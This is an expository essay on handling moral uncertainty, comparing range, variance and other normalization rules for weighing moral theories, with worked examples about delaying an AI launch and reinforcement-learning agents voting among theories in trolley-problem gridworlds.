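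The charge of partisanship is only partly right, because the formula favors whichever theory has the most at stake. Hedden noted that the average view swamps totalism when the population increase is small enough. In decisions about extinction, however, the advantage nearly always goes to totalism or a close relative. Whether that is unfair depends on whether the theories really share a unit of value. If a living person's life has the same value on both theories, ignoring the difference in stakes is like ignoring how bad it would be to ignite the atmosphere. If there is no fact about how the theories compare, the larger number only reflects the choice of units and should not decide anything.

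Greaves and Ord take a middle position. They have "some sympathy" with readers who see the result as a reason to reject the formula, and they do not argue against that reaction. But they distinguish between two kinds of unlikely outcome. People sensibly insure their homes although they will probably never make a claim. By contrast, in Pascal's Mugging, a case they adapt from Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks for your wallet, claims to have secret powers, and promises any reward you name. If you give his claim any credence at all, expected utility theory seems to tell you to hand over the wallet once the promised reward is large enough, which looks wrong.

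They think the extinction case is more like insurance, because an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1 percent credence in totalism or a Critical Level view. This defense is weaker than it looks in their own example, because at a ratio of 99 to one, someone with exactly 1 percent credence in totalism is indifferent about the sacrifice. But 1 percent is far more than enough for space settlement, or for the AI example with a large future.

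Greaves and Ord find another implication of the limit argument harder to defend. The formula leads to a version of the Repugnant Conclusion, in which the lives in the larger population are barely above the blended critical level. This holds however low the credence in totalism and Critical Level views, as long as it is not zero. Greaves and Ord accept that this resembles Pascal's Mugging. They suggest fixing it with a narrow change to how the formula treats tiny probabilities of enormous stakes, which would leave their results about extinction and settlement intact. But a remedy designed for factual uncertainty might not work for moral uncertainty.

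Bostrom had proposed a different approach in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty towards a solution*. He imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. If egoism has 90 percent of the delegates and total utilitarianism 10 percent, the parliament mostly serves self-interest but makes concessions on the issues that matter most to utilitarians, perhaps by funding research on extinction risk. A theory with low credence can therefore influence decisions without controlling them. This works best when delegates can trade across many decisions, or when a compromise such as a shorter delay is available.

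### What changes under other normalizations

All the numerical thresholds above depend on the one-to-one exchange rate. Greaves and Ord find that swamping becomes considerably harder if one rescales the theories by their structure to give them equal say, though it can still occur under some rules. They say the outcome depends on whether one equalizes the range or the variance, which options one includes, and (for variance) how one weights those options. They consider the details too messy to be worth setting out, and give no calculations.

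Whether totalism dominates can depend on which options are used to set the exchange rate. Lockhart's rule sets the rate separately for each decision. In the three-option AI example, the rate therefore adjusts to the size of the future, and a larger future does not change the advice. The limit argument assumes that the rate does not change with the population, so it does not apply to this rule. If the rate is instead fixed once for a broad set of options, totalism can still swamp its rivals in a decision that involves an unusually large number of lives.

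Greaves and Ord share Sepielli's worry that rescaling each decision separately makes rankings depend on which options are available, but they also think it is difficult to define a broader set of options precisely. Range normalization also requires every theory to have a best and a worst option, and totalism has neither if populations can always be larger. Greaves and Ord cite this problem as one of the reasons Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord preferred to equalize the variance.

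## Variance normalization and the arguments for it, 2013 to 2020

Range normalization sets a theory's scale using only its best and worst options, whereas variance normalization uses every option. Variance normalization rescales theories so that they all have the same variance across the options. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it measures how widely a theory's values are spread.

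Owen Cotton-Barratt proved the main results in an unpublished note, *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). The results belong to social choice theory, the study of how to combine different people's preferences, but they grew out of conversations about moral uncertainty. MacAskill applied them to moral theories in his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), and called the rule "variance voting." MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord then published a fuller case in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They say in the introduction that they argue "tentatively" for the rule, and their arguments support that wording better than the paper's last sentence, which calls variance normalization "uniquely best" among rules of its kind.

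### The formula

To rescale a theory, subtract its mean choiceworthiness from each option's choiceworthiness, then divide by the standard deviation:

N(A) = (CW(A) − mean) / standard deviation

The decision-maker multiplies each theory's rescaled numbers by her credence in it, adds them up, and picks the option with the highest total. Statisticians call these rescaled numbers z-scores and use them to compare quantities that have no common unit. Subtracting the mean is optional, because it leaves the gaps between options unchanged. If a theory ranks all options equally, its standard deviation is zero, so its numbers can't be divided by it, but such a theory can't affect the choice anyway.

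In the earlier three-option choice about AI, the person-affecting losses are zero, 22 million and 540 million lives. Their mean is 187 million and their standard deviation is 250 million, so launching now, which has zero loss, scores 187 / 250, or 0.75. The totalist gains have a standard deviation of 0.41 quadrillion.

| Option | Person-affecting view, rescaled | Totalism, rescaled | Total at equal credence |
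|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.75 | −1.22 | −0.24 |
| One-year delay | 0.66 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Ten-year delay | −1.41 | 1.22 | −0.09 |

The rule recommends the one-year delay, as Lockhart's did. It switches to launching now if credence in totalism is below 7 percent and to the ten-year delay if it is above 63 percent. Lockhart's thresholds were 8 and 66 percent. Under this rule, one life on the person-affecting view counts as much as about 1.6 million lives on totalism. A larger future would not change the advice under either rule.

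The Borda rule is simpler because it uses only rankings. An option scores a point for every option it beats and loses a point for every option that beats it. The two views rank the three options in opposite orders, so at equal credence all three score zero and the rule favors none of them. It ignores that a one-year delay loses very little value on the person-affecting view. MacAskill therefore reserves the Borda rule for theories that supply only a ranking.

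Variance depends on how finely the options are divided. If launching on Monday and launching on Tuesday count as two options, the threshold for the ten-year delay rises from 63 to 65 percent. That shift is smaller than under the rules that Sen and Sepielli mentioned, and *Moral Uncertainty* removes it by giving the options weights that sum to one. Monday and Tuesday then share the weight that "launch now" had, and the threshold returns to 63 percent.

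These weights also allow the rule to handle some theories that, like totalism, have no best or worst option. For example, suppose the first option in an endless list gains one unit, the second two, the third three and so on, with weights of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. The gains have no upper limit, yet the variance is exactly 2. If the gains double at each step instead, the mean is infinite and the rule cannot be applied. The rule can therefore rescale totalism only if the weights shrink fast enough as populations grow.

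### Equal say and what normalization is for

Sen and Sepielli had objected that nothing singles out one way of rescaling theories. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that equal say can serve as the test for choosing one. *Moral Uncertainty* states the principle as the requirement that a theory's influence over a wide variety of decisions be in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it and to nothing else.

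The motive for variance normalization is to stay neutral about which theory is true, and an exchange rate between theories can easily favor one of them. If someone matches average and total utilitarianism in a one-person world, a unit of average welfare counts the same as a unit of total welfare, and total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision, as in Hedden's example. If they are matched in a world of 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism determines almost every decision instead.

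In a second example, a theory forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Suppose someone has one-in-a-million credence in this theory and is otherwise a utilitarian, and both theories put the same value on saving a life. Lying is then as bad in expectation as losing 10⁹⁴ lives, so she may not lie even to save everyone on Earth. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call this conclusion "perverse."

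They distinguish three purposes a normalization might serve. It might reflect how theories really compare, just as an economist might think the gap between best and worst really is equally large for everyone. It might override the real comparison. If one person's preferences were so intense that they would settle every collective decision, a society might scale them down out of fairness. Or it might supply a common scale where no real comparison exists. Voters who score candidates from 0 to 10 can add up their scores without believing that one voter's 10 expresses the same strength of feeling as another's.

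The three disagree about whether equal say bears on how theories really compare, and their paper takes no position on which aim is right. MacAskill and *Moral Uncertainty* are more definite and recommend variance voting only for theories that have no common unit.

That restriction matters for the choice about AI because totalism and the person-affecting view seem to share a unit. If they do, MacAskill would leave them on their shared scale and equalize only the variance of the pair as a whole with that of other theories. Totalism would keep its full advantage over the person-affecting view, and the ten-year delay would win at a credence in totalism of about one in a million. Variance voting in this form prevents swamping between these two theories only if they cannot be compared. Anyone who thinks they can be compared, and still wants equal say, has to defend overriding the true exchange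 rate.

### Four shapes of theory

Before giving proofs, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord test the rules on four kinds of theory that differ in how they spread value across the options. On a Top-Heavy theory, most options are close to the best and a few are terrible. On a Bottom-Heavy theory, most are close to the worst and a few are extremely good. On a Bipolar theory, options fall into two clusters, for example if violating rights is always about equally wrong and everything else is about equally permissible. On an Outlier theory, such as utilitarianism with very distant upper and lower limits on value, most options are roughly alike but a few are extremely good or extremely bad.

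The paper also introduces two rules that resemble variance normalization but avoid squaring. One equalizes the mean absolute difference, the average gap between two options picked at random. The other equalizes the mean absolute deviation around the median, the average gap between an option and the middle-ranked one.

Suppose there are ten options. The Bipolar theory puts five at the top and five at the bottom, and the Outlier theory puts one at the top, one at the bottom and eight halfway between. The Top-Heavy theory puts nine at the top and one at the bottom, and the Bottom-Heavy theory does the reverse. The table shows the gap between the best and worst options under each rule, as a multiple of the Bipolar theory's gap.

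| What the rule makes equal | Bipolar | Outlier | Top-Heavy | Bottom-Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst (Lockhart) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap between best and average (Sepielli) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Gap between average and worst (Sen) | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Variance | 1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Mean absolute deviation around the median | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

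Top-Heavy and Bottom-Heavy theories are mirror images, so an even-handed rule should give them gaps of the same size. The rule in Sepielli's question gives the Top-Heavy theory a gap nine times as large as the Bottom-Heavy theory's, and Sen's rule does the opposite. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both rules, saying they see no reason to treat rare disasters differently from rare windfalls.

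An online post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, makes such a case. Someone choosing at random can expect the average value of the options, and someone choosing well gets the best. An agent's job is to get from the first to the second, so the distance between them is meaningful, while the worst option has no comparable role. This is a reason to prefer the rule in Sepielli's question, and the test case doesn't rebut it. But the argument assumes that choosing at random is a sensible baseline, which is doubtful when the list of options is somewhat arbitrary.

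The case against range normalization is that it gives Bipolar theories too much influence relative to Outlier ones. In one example, Sophie has 99 percent credence in a form of utilitarianism on which no outcome is better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If the range covers every option she could ever face, a lie on the absolutist theory is as bad as the worst thing that can happen on utilitarianism, so she must tell the truth. With a family of four, she could lie only if her credence in absolutism were below about one in five billion.

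Variance normalization shrinks the Bipolar theory's gap, but whether the gap shrinks enough depends on how options are weighted. Suppose half of all options are wrong on the absolutist theory, so that lying is two standard deviations worse than telling the truth. With Sophie's credences, saving four lives outweighs the lie if the standard deviation on utilitarianism is below 198 lives. Most everyday choices involve far fewer lives than that. But variance squares each deviation, so options near the ten-billion limits can greatly increase it. If those options have a combined weight of more than about four in ten quadrillion, the standard deviation exceeds 198 lives and Sophie must again tell the truth. If the theories were instead normalized by mean absolute deviation around the median, those options could have a combined weight of up to one in 50 million before she had to tell the truth.

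So the example that defeats range normalization can also defeat variance normalization. The same effect would leave totalism with little influence on smaller matters if the list included options that decide whether humanity has a vast future, because those options would set totalism's scale.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord regard the cases as suggestive at most. They think we cannot use intuition to choose among variance, the mean absolute difference and the mean absolute deviation around the median, so they turn to mathematics.

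### Distance from indifference

A theory on which all options are equally choiceworthy never affects a decision. The geometric argument treats this indifferent theory as a zero point and measures any other theory's influence by its distance from that point. Every other theory is scaled to the same distance, which it can reach through one large gap in choiceworthiness between options or through many small ones.

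With two options, A and B, each theory can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the choiceworthiness of A on the horizontal axis and the choiceworthiness of B on the vertical axis. Theories that are indifferent between the options lie on the diagonal, where the two values are equal. For example, three theories might score A and B at −4 and 1, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1. The gaps between A and B are 5, 1 and 3, and the distances to the diagonal are 3.5, 0.7 and 2.1. Giving the theories equal say means scaling each one up or down until all three are equally far from the diagonal.

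Each further option adds a dimension, but the nearest indifferent theory is always the one that scores every option at the original theory's mean. Its distance from the original theory is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean, which equals the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of options. Theories that score the same options and are equally far from indifference therefore have equal variances. The paper's proof omits the multiplier, which is harmless when every theory scores the same options. The omission would matter if someone averaged distances over decisions with different numbers of options, since decisions with more options would count for more.

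All this assumes that distance means straight-line distance. Mathematicians use others, and each leads to a different rule.

| Distance between two theories | Score that the nearest indifferent theory gives every option | What the rule makes equal |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line: square root of the summed squared differences | The mean | Variance |
| Taxicab: sum of the differences | The median | Mean absolute deviation around the median |
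| Largest single difference | Halfway between best and worst | Range |

In 2014 MacAskill found taxicab distance just as intuitive as straight-line distance, and claimed only that the argument narrowed the candidates to two rules. Cotton-Barratt had considered the largest single difference as a distance in his note and rejected it. The 2020 paper allows all three distances and mentions an infinite family between them. Range normalization, which Sophie's case was meant to eliminate, is therefore a candidate again. The argument still excludes Sen's rule and the one in Sepielli's question, because neither corresponds to a natural distance.

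The paper favors straight-line distance because it is the only distance in this family that treats every direction in the space alike. It is hard to see why this should matter morally. Each axis stands for an option, and a fair rule should not depend on which option has which label, but all three distances already meet that requirement. Straight-line distance also stays the same when the axes rotate to point somewhere between the options, but a rotated axis doesn't stand for anything a person could choose. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede that "mathematical taste" might lead someone to prefer one of the three, and that it is unclear which.

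*Geometry on the Utility Space* (2015) proves that only one Riemannian metric respects the natural symmetries of the space of possible preferences. This is the round metric, which measures distance as on the surface of a sphere and fits naturally with straight-line distance. The theorem does not compare it with taxicab distance or the largest single difference, because a Riemannian metric by definition looks like straight-line distance at small scales, and those two do not. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use the round metric only to people who already want a Riemannian one.

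### Voting power

The other argument starts from voting power in elections, which is the chance that a person's vote decides the result if all the ways other people might vote are equally likely. For moral theories, the counterpart of a single vote is a tiny amount of credence.

Suppose someone's credence in a theory rises by a tiny amount p, and the theory's rescaled values put option A ahead of option B by d. The rest of her credence favors A or B by a margin that nobody knows in advance. The extra credence changes her decision only if the rest favors B by less than about p × d. For small p, the chance of this is proportional to p × d. Averaged over all pairs of options, the chance is proportional to the mean absolute difference between the theory's values, so a rule that gives every theory the same chance of changing the decision has to equalize that difference across theories.

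According to utilitarianism, changing a decision about whether a million people die matters vastly more than changing one about whether to prick someone with a pin. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore multiply the chance of changing the decision by d, how much better the new choice is on the theory in question. That chance is itself proportional to p × d, so the expected gain is proportional to p × d². Averaged over all pairs of options, d² is exactly twice the variance, so giving every theory the same expected gain means equalizing the variance.

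Measuring the gain requires a unit, but normalization is supposed to provide that unit, so the argument risks being circular. The paper deals with this by requiring that the scale used to choose among options also be the scale used to measure gains. It proves that variance normalization is the only rule that meets this requirement and gives all theories the same expected gain, leaving aside theories that are indifferent between all options. The requirement only makes the rule consistent with itself. If two theories did share a unit, their expected gains in that unit could still be very unequal.

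The proof also assumes a great deal of ignorance:

- Before anyone knows the details, the rest of the person's credence is as likely to favor one option as another, so relabeling the options changes no probabilities.
- Any pattern of preferences among the options is possible, so near-ties can always occur.
- The chance that an option appears in a decision does not depend on which other options appear with it.

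Two technical conditions keep the probabilities smooth and the averages finite.

The third assumption is unrealistic for AI, where a one-year delay and a ten-year delay will nearly always both be options. The first is more troubling, because it describes someone who has no idea which other theories she believes. A person who divides her credence between totalism and a person-affecting view knows which theory opposes totalism and on which questions, so equal expected gains behind a veil of ignorance do not guarantee the two theories equal influence on the decisions she will actually make. Ordinary voting power has the same limitation. Its definition ignores how other people actually vote, so a voter in a safe district has as much of it as a voter in a marginal one.

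*Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports another advantage Cotton-Barratt found: variance normalization resists strategic exaggeration by people who don't know each other's preferences. If a voter's true gap between two options is d and she reports a gap of e, her expected gain from that pair is proportional to e × d. Among all reports with the same variance, the honest one makes the total gain across pairs largest. Under range normalization, she does better by giving every option either the top or the bottom score. This is a good reason to use variance in elections, but it doesn't apply to moral theories because, as *Moral Uncertainty* points out, a person who misdescribes a theory in her own deliberation deceives only herself.

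### How much of the choice is still arbitrary

Two of the steps in the argument for variance rest on judgments about what is natural. The preference for straight-line distance is weakly supported. The preference for expected gain over the chance of being decisive is better supported, because a rule meant to maximize expected choiceworthiness should count how much is at stake as well as which theory prevails. The published abstract of *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* claims only that variance "most plausibly" gives equal say.

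The paper adds that variance is the only rule that both arguments support. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the geometric argument supports variance only for people who have already chosen straight-line distance. Nearly all the support for variance comes from the voting argument, which *Moral Uncertainty* also finds more compelling. The voting argument would also give a better reason for choosing straight-line distance than the symmetry of the space does, since it explains why gaps should count by their squares. If the voting argument's ignorance assumptions fail, there is little reason to prefer variance to the rules based on absolute differences.

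The paper also compares only rules that rescale each theory independently of the others. *Best utility normalisation method to date?* describes a different type of rule, based on an imaginary lottery that picks one theory at random and follows the option it ranks highest. A theory's zero point is the lottery's expected value under that theory, and its unit is the gap between that value and the value of its top option. In the AI example, a lottery with equal chances would lead to launching now half the time and to a ten-year delay the other half. On the person-affecting view, the lottery's expected loss is 270 million lives, compared with none for launching now. Under totalism, its expected value is half a quadrillion lives, compared with a full quadrillion for the delay. The exchange rate is the same as Lockhart's.

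The difference appears when someone adds the hundred-year delay from the earlier example.

| Rule | Credence in totalism needed for a ten-year delay, three options | The same, with a hundred-year delay added |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 66% | 11% |
| Variance | 63% | 11% |
| Mean absolute difference | 66% | 13% |
| Mean absolute deviation around the median | 66% | 15% |
| Random lottery between theories | 66% | 66% |

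The lottery rule ignores the new option because neither theory would ever pick it, though a third theory that favored a hundred-year delay would bring the problem back. Switching among the other four rules, a choice that Sen and Sepielli called arbitrary, moves the threshold by at most four percentage points in either column, while adding one option that neither theory would pick moves it by at least 50 points under all four. Most of the arbitrariness in this example therefore comes from the list of options, and the proofs about variance take that list, or the probabilities of facing different lists, as given.

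## Which options count: narrow and broad versions

Anyone who uses an equal-say rule has to decide which options to count. In the example with the hundred-year delay, that choice mattered far more than the choice between variance and its alternatives. Versions of the rule can be narrow or broad, in Sen's terms. Narrow versions count only the options in the decision at hand and rescale the theories for each decision, as Lockhart did. Broad versions rescale the theories once, over all the decisions the person might face, and then keep the same exchange rate between them.

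Suppose someone has 60 percent credence in utilitarianism and 40 percent in a Kantian theory on which lying is a serious wrong. She faces two kinds of decision equally often.

| Decision | Utilitarianism | Kantian theory |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to tell a small, useful lie | Lie, by 1 point | Tell the truth, by 10 points |
| Whether to move a donation to a better charity | Move it, by 10 points | Leave it, by 1 point |

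With two equally weighted options, the variance is a quarter of the squared gap between them. A narrow rule therefore rescales every gap in the table to the same size, so utilitarianism wins both decisions because it has the higher credence, and she tells the lie. A broad rule averages over both decisions. The average squared gap is 50.5 on each theory, so neither theory's numbers need rescaling. Lying then scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, and telling the truth scores 0.4 × 10 = 4. Each decision goes to the theory with the larger gap, so she tells the truth and moves the donation.

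Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord recommend the broad version, mainly because narrow rules ignore such differences in stakes, as Sepielli had objected.

### Advice that runs in a circle

Their other reason is a proof that any narrow rule of this kind can give circular advice. It uses three options and three theories, here called R, S and T.

| Option | R (credence 0.4) | S (credence 0.3) | T (credence 0.3) |
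|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When a decision has only two options, rescaling makes the gap between them the same size under every theory, so every narrow rule picks the option favored by the theories with more total credence.

- Between A and B, theories R and T favor B, with a combined credence of 0.7. The advice is B.
- Between B and C, theories R and S favor C, also with 0.7. The advice is C.
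- Between C and A, theories S and T favor A, with 0.6. The advice is A.

She should prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. A broad rule avoids this cycle. If the three pairs are equally likely to come up, the theories already have the same average variance, so their scores need no adjustment. A then scores 0.9, B 1.0 and C 1.1. The broad rule ranks C above A, although most of her credence is in theories that favor A, because C is better by two points on R and worse by only one on each of S and T.

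Circular advice could leave her worse off on every theory. Suppose she holds A and a trader offers to swap it for B for a fee worth a tenth of a point on every theory. Under a narrow rule, she should accept, then pay the same fee to swap B for C, and again to swap C for A. She ends up with A again, three-tenths of a point worse off on all three theories. The same would happen with any fee below one point, since each swap gains exactly one point on the theories that favor it.

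Someone who divides her credence unequally between just two theories cannot fall into this circle. In each two-option choice, a narrow rule follows the theory she finds more credible and turns to the other only if the first rates the options equally, so her choices form a consistent ranking. Awkwardly, when the only options are to launch AI or to wait, narrow equal say gives the same advice as Gracely, who wanted people to act on the most defensible theory and ignore the rest. Apart from breaking ties, the less credible theory has influence only when there is a third option, such as a compromise.

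With three or more theories, a circle among a short, a medium and a long delay requires at least one theory to rank the medium delay last. A theory might do so if, for instance, a medium delay were long enough for a reckless rival to take the lead but too short for safety research to produce useful results. Most theories would probably rank the medium delay between the other two.

### The case for the narrow version

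*Moral Uncertainty*, which appeared in the same year and shares two authors with the paper, comes down on the other side. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer narrow versions, though they say they are not confident. (Their broad version also differs slightly from the paper's, since it covers all conceivable options.)

One of their reasons is that people can use a narrow rule in practice. To apply a broad one, a person would need to know roughly where an option falls among all possible options, and she will usually have no idea. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord concede this. They reply that they want a criterion of rightness, an account of what makes a choice correct, and that which procedure people should follow is a separate question. That distinction is fair in philosophy, but it leaves an official who has to decide about AI without usable advice.

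The other reason concerns theories on which some options cannot be compared. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord describe someone who is 99.99 percent confident in utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.01 percent to a view on which one person's welfare can never be weighed against another's. She can save a hundred lives, prevent a different person's headache, or do nothing. On the minority view, both helpful options are better than doing nothing, but neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

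One way to include such a view in the calculation is to fill in the missing comparisons with every set of numbers that fits it, and recommend an option only if it comes out ahead with every set. In some sets, the headache will score a trillion and the hundred lives will score 1. Even 0.01 percent credence in the view would then block the obvious advice, and the same would happen in almost every other decision. The book calls this problem infectious incomparability.

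Narrow variance normalization limits this problem. In the least favorable set of numbers, the headache scores 1, doing nothing scores 0 and saving the lives scores barely more than 0. After rescaling, the headache is ahead of the lives by about 2.1 standard deviations. On utilitarianism the lives are ahead by the same amount, and because utilitarianism has nearly all the credence, saving the lives wins. A broad rule does not cap the lead in this way. If the prior probability of facing this decision were one in a trillion, the filled-in numbers could put all of the minority view's variance into it, and the headache could be two million standard deviations ahead. This problem matters for population ethics because one way to be neutral about extra people is to treat outcomes with different populations as incomparable.

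Sepielli objected that narrow rules treat decisions as equally important when they are not, and that their exchange rates are inconsistent. In the book, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord respond that they use variance voting only for theories that cannot be compared, so there is no true exchange rate for the rule to get wrong. This answers the objection about inconsistency, but does much less to answer the one about stakes, which needs no comparison between theories.

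Contraction consistency is the requirement that removing options nobody would have chosen should not change the choice. Suppose Jason, a manager, is hiring one of three candidates. A is a single mother with no other job prospects, B is the best qualified, and C is a young black man from a poor background.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | A, B, C |
| Non-consequentialism | 30% | B, C, A |
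| Consequentialism | 40% | C, A, B |

The Borda rule picks C. If A withdraws, 60 percent of Jason's credence favors B over C, and the job goes to B. Narrow variance voting can reverse in the same way. In the example with R, S and T, it picks C from the full list but A when B is unavailable.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think it would be reasonable to find this compelling and switch to a broad rule, but they are unmoved by the usual reasons for requiring consistency. They find the argument from the trader's scheme dubious, citing the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who has argued that people with circular preferences need not fall for it. The other usual reason is that inconsistent voting rules reward tactical voting, which is not a concern when the voters are theories.

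Neither version is clearly better. The broad rule accounts for differences in stakes and is unaffected by changes to the agenda, but only if someone can say which decisions a person might face and how likely each is.

### The fundamental prior

A broad rule needs a measure, which is a set of weights over the possible options or decisions. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord would calculate a theory's variance within each possible decision, then average these variances, weighting each by the probability of that decision.

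The obvious source of those probabilities is the person's current beliefs about the decisions she will face, but those beliefs change. Suppose an official moves to a job in AI policy and comes to expect many decisions that affect human survival. The stakes of such decisions are vast under totalism, so its average variance rises, and rescaling then makes each future life count for less in everything she decides. It is hard to believe that a new job should do that. The paper also notes that a person might be advised to choose an option while knowing that choosing it would shift the exchange rate and make her wish she had chosen another.

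The paper therefore proposes using the person's fundamental prior, the credences she would start from before considering any evidence. Evidence cannot alter this prior, so the exchange rate stays fixed. If probabilities are purely subjective, her prior is a brute fact about her psychology, and two officials who agreed on all the evidence and had the same credence in every moral theory could still receive different advice. If there are objective constraints on rational priors, someone has to say what they are. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord stay out of that debate and note only that everyone has some prior, which is enough to define a variance but not to calculate one.

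### When totalism's variance is infinite

The choice of prior matters a great deal for totalism, because the number of lives at stake has no upper limit. Variance normalization can handle such a theory only if the prior's weights shrink fast enough as the stakes grow.

The variance can be infinite if the weights of options follow a power law. Suppose options come in sizes of 1 life at stake, 10 lives, 100 lives and so on, and each size has a tenth of the weight of the one before. An option's contribution to the variance is roughly its weight times the square of its size. Each step up multiplies the square by 100 and the weight by one tenth, so each size contributes ten times as much as the one before, and the variance grows without limit as larger sizes are included.

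| How much the weight falls for each tenfold rise in lives at stake | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Infinite | Infinite |
| 32 times | Finite | Infinite |
| 100 times | Finite | Infinite |
| 1,000 times | Finite | Finite |

The variance is finite only if the weight falls by more than a factor of 100 at each step. Otherwise, the standard deviation is infinite and the rule can't divide by it. Treating any gap divided by infinity as zero would leave totalism with no influence on any decision, even one about extinction. The equal-say proof for variance doesn't cover this case, because its definition of fairness requires the average to be finite for every theory.

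Setting a maximum size for the future makes the variance finite, but the advice then depends on that maximum. In the second row of the table, options with more than *x* lives at stake have a total weight of 1/*x*^1.5. If *M* is the largest number of lives that could be at stake, the standard deviation is about the square root of 3√*M*. If the person-affecting view follows the same law but stops at the eight billion people now alive, its standard deviation is about 520 lives.

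| Largest possible future | Standard deviation on totalism | Totalist lives that count as much as one person-affecting life |
|---|---|---|
| 70 trillion lives | 5,000 lives | 10 |
| 100 quadrillion lives | 31,000 lives | 59 |
| 10²³ lives | 970,000 lives | 1,900 |

Every time the largest possible future grows by a factor of 10,000, totalism's standard deviation grows by a factor of ten. In a decision whose stakes stay fixed, such as how to spend a health budget, totalism therefore loses nine-tenths of its influence merely because the decision-maker now thinks more people might live in the future. But in a decision about whether there will be a future at all, the stakes grow by a factor of 10,000 while the standard deviation grows only tenfold, so totalism's influence grows a thousandfold. A broad rule can thus weaken totalism in everyday decisions while letting the size of the future settle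 a decision about extinction, including one about delaying AI.

A prior with thin enough tails would keep the variance finite, but it is hard to see what evidence would support one, and the thickness of the tail would then determine how much totalism counts. Another solution is to equalize the mean absolute difference instead of the variance. Because this statistic doesn't square the gaps, it stays finite as long as the weight falls by more than a factor of ten at each step, which is a practical reason to prefer it for a theory like totalism. A narrow rule avoids the problem altogether, since a finite list of options with finite values always has a finite variance.

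### Teaching an agent to vote

Computer scientists faced the same questions when they tried to build the rule into a machine. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take the actions that bring the most reward. Ecoffet and Lehman replaced the single reward with one for each moral theory and gave the agent a fixed credence in each theory (*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, 2021).

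Philosophers usually treat an option as a complete course of events, but an agent takes many small steps, and each step affects which decisions it faces later. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore scored each action on each theory by the total choiceworthiness expected from then on. They took the variance of each theory's scores across the available actions, averaged it over all the situations the agent encountered, and used the result to rescale the scores. The agent then chose the action with the highest credence-weighted sum of rescaled scores.

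They also gave a new argument for this average. Suppose each theory has the same voting budget for a whole episode, a vote uses up the square of its size, and votes must be proportional to the theory's real gaps between actions. If the sequence of situations is fixed, a theory that uses its full budget casts exactly the votes that this form of variance voting assigns to it.

The method is broad in one respect, because a single exchange rate applies to every situation. However, the weights come from how often the agent faces each situation, which depends on the agent's choices. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord preferred a fundamental prior for this reason, and an example in Ecoffet and Lehman's appendix supports their worry about regret.

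In the example, two theories with equal credence disagree about a first choice, and each has 100 points at stake. A second choice follows, in which the theory that won the first has 20 points at stake and the other has 4. Winning therefore raises a theory's average variance, which shrinks its vote, so the other theory should have won the first choice. If the agent switches, the same thing happens in reverse, so it never settles on a policy. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that an agent that chose each way at random half the time would be stable, but they did not test this.

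### Trolleys on a grid

The experiments used gridworlds, simple simulated environments in which an agent moves from square to square. The experiments adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is heading for several people and someone can intervene by harming others. During training, the number of people on the main track, X, varied from 1 to 10. Everyone harmed counted under utilitarianism, but only the people harmed by the agent's own action counted under deontology.

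In the basic version, the agent could divert the trolley onto a track with one bystander. Under variance voting, the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert it fell as X rose, as one would hope. Ecoffet and Lehman compared this with Nash voting, in which each theory's votes are allocated in the way that best serves it. When the agent faced only one such dilemma, the theory with more credence always won under Nash voting, whatever X was. A strictly narrow variance rule would have done the same, because there were only two outcomes to choose between. Variance voting responded to the stakes because it used an average over many values of X.

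A second version added the option of pushing a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, and put two people on the side track instead of one. Utilitarianism ranked pushing first, deontology ranked doing nothing first, and both ranked diverting the trolley second. Variance voting chose diverting when the credences were fairly close, but Nash voting almost never did.

A third version tested how well the agent anticipated its own later choices. A guard protected the large man, so the agent had to lie to the guard before it could push the man. Lying and then not pushing was worse than doing nothing according to deontology, and no better according to utilitarianism. Agents trained with a standard method often lied and then didn't push. The utilitarian score for lying assumed that utilitarianism would also control the next step, but deontology outvoted it there. Scoring each action by what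 the compromise agent would do next largely removed the error. The same error is possible in any plan made in stages. A totalist who values a one-year delay for the safety work it makes possible has to ask whether the same divided decision-maker would use the year for that work.

### The doomsday button

The most damaging result for variance voting came from adding an action that neither theory would ever recommend, one that triggered a "doomsday" event and harmed a great many people.

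| Theory | Divert, harming 1 | Do nothing, harming X | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The agent never chose doomsday, but having the option led it to do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. Adding doomsday increased utilitarianism's variance much more than deontology's, so rescaling shrank utilitarianism's preference for diverting.

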